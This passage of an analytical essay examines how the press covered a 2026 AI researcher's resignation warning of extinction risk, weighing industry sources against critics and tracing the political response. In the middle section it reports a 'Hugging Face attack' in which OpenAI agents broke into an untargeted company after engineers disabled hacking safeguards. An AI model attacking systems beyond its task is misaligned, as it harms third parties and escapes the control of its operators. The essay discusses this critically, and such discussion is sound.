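The science writer Philip Ball complained in Prospect that a junior researcher had set off a panic and that journalists had shown "dismayingly" little interest in where the claims came from. In his account, reporters too readily believe people in the industry, whether cheerful or frightened, seemingly assuming that those who make the technology must know best. They either ignore other voices or put them in a "sceptics box". Ball quotes Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle" and wants many different kinds of expertise to counter the power that technology companies are amassing.

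The seven articles fit the first half of that complaint, but they don't fit the second half very well, because most of them didn't give sceptics even a box. Other coverage did include critics. *Wired* interviewed Timnit Gebru as well as Coxon, and Ball's own articles quoted several academics. This is also consistent with Bender's point, since a reader who saw only the first day's news would have missed these critics.

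Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but objects that nobody asked Hubinger how he arrived at his number. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack, which had been public for weeks. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether he had any other evidence. The criticism is fair. An insider's job adds little to evidence that is already public, though that doesn't make the evidence bad.

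Natasha Lennard directed her criticism at the executives who joined in later that week. She argues that the people who profit from the AI boom are likely to be the same people who would profit from investment in AI safety. She also objects to a story that allows only apocalypse or salvation and leaves out data centres and military AI. Her point about profit applies to a chief executive who sells both the models and the safeguards, but hardly to Coxon, who had suggested that the companies might have to stop improving their models.

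Forlini had a more practical complaint, that Coxon never told the public what to do. Coxon warned in his thread that readers might be dead by 2030, but he addressed his proposals to AI researchers and, in passing, to governments.

Althouse's *I’m real and these are my real beliefs* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that some critics on the political right accused Coxon, "with little evidence", of being a plant meant to frighten lawmakers into restricting the industry. Coxon told the newspaper that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it.

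### Whose interest an industry source serves

The charges of marketing and of a plot both assume that Coxon was serving somebody's interest. The best reply is that he and Hubinger were criticising their own employers. Coxon said neither company was acting responsibly. Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He said this weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion, when a marketing department would be unlikely to choose such a message.

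Money doesn't explain Coxon's behaviour well either. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised its staff for understanding the danger less well than Anthropic's.

The reply has limits. Hubinger praised Anthropic for "trying its best", and a company with a reputation for candour may benefit when its staff are candid. Nolan also points out that both companies would have to disclose their risks, perhaps including existential ones, to investors before selling shares. Admitting a risk does a company less harm if it must soon disclose that risk anyway. Even so, a statement that could embarrass the speaker's employer deserves more trust than one that could only help it.

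"Industry source" therefore describes where someone works, not what they will say or whom it will help. Hubinger and Huang are both industry sources, but in the same *Philadelphia Inquirer* article, Hubinger gave his odds of extinction while Huang celebrated OpenAI's newest model with the words "AGI has arrived", meaning that AI had become as capable as people. Coxon went from industry source to former employee during Tuesday without any change of opinion. Vicsek and colleagues found that former employees tend to appear in critical articles, but a study that recorded only employers would have missed Hubinger's criticism.

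Bender's objection still holds, because it isn't about money. Coxon, Hubinger and Altman disagree about how dangerous AI is, but they all think it is about to become extraordinarily powerful. A reporter who quotes one of them against another reports a real disagreement, but still hasn't spoken to anyone who doubts that prediction, or who would ask first about power bills or content moderators' pay.

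Another reply is that many scientists outside the companies, such as Yoshua Bengio, share the worry. Expert surveys also support it, but they don't support Hubinger's number. Nolan calls Hubinger's estimate close to the 10% that researchers gave in a 2022 survey for extinction or a similar disaster through loss of control. But the survey question set no deadline. Hubinger was talking about the next ten years, so his claim is much stronger. Axios explains that "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory. People outside hear it as they would hear a Boeing engineer give the same odds of disaster for the next aircraft.

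### What builders know

Coxon was an excellent witness to what his colleagues said at work, an account no sociologist in London could have supplied. His junior rank hardly matters here, since a new employee can report talk of "crunch time" as well as a director can, and perhaps more freely.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that AI company staff also use new models weeks before the public does and see early results from future ones months ahead. They have the best evidence of how quickly models are improving, and an outsider who calls superintelligence a fantasy is making a technical forecast with less evidence.

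The Hugging Face attack is a harder case because it raised questions about both software and management. Coxon told CNN that OpenAI's agents had broken in "entirely of their own accord". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Ball cites, emphasised that engineers had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She thought the operators could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention.

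The two accounts are compatible. The agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, and people had made it possible. An off switch is also little help if developers don't notice what is happening, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that they didn't. But the choice of account affects who gets blamed. Many reports said the agents "went rogue", which puts the blame on the machine rather than on a company that a regulator can fine. It took someone outside the laboratories, Mitchell, to say that OpenAI lacked proper security, and she didn't need secret information to do it.

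Knowing how to build AI is much less help in understanding its effects on society. Whether a rogue system could kill everyone depends partly on how it thinks, but also on how laboratories sell dangerous materials, how armies guard their weapons and how quickly governments react. People don't learn about the last three by training language models, nor do they learn whether China and the United States would honour a treaty. Bernie Sanders told *Newsnight* that one would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves are worried. That is reasonable up to a point, but he was treating expertise in one part of the problem as expertise in all of it.

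The same mistake can make people too hopeful. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, which Ball says leaves people who develop drugs staring into the distance. The introduction to Ball's article goes too far the other way with its claim that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. That may be true of their forecasts about the economy, but not of their accounts of what is happening inside their own companies.

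### What followed in politics

Politicians responded quickly. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a Labour MP in Britain had proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Gaydio reported that Darren Jones, a former British minister, wrote to Andy Burnham calling for a multinational treaty and citing Hubinger's comments. Sanders prepared a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers".

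The thread probably didn't cause all of this by itself. Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed their statement in July, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked for binding rules two days before Coxon resigned. Earlier resignations with much the same message had also received far less attention. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about a million in its first two days.

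Lichtenberg suggests that the audience had changed. By September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought building data centres rapidly was not good, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. If that is why people were ready to listen, the distraction argument is partly backwards in this case, because anger about present harms helped a warning of extinction to spread. This is only a guess, because the summer's break-ins and Hubinger's reply also set Coxon's post apart from Sharma's, and a single case isn't enough to separate the effects of these differences.

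Lichtenberg's other explanation is an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence. Because a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, the 150 million views are not evidence either way about whether Coxon was right.

In the week after the resignation, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all urged a slowdown, and on 14 September Trump called the danger a hoax. On 29 September Trump and technology executives signed the voluntary White House accord. The accord came three weeks after Coxon's posts, but the timing doesn't show that the coverage led to it, and executives had been asking for rules before he resigned. Because the companies write the accord's safety standards, it won't reassure anyone who believed Coxon when he said that neither of his employers was acting responsibly.
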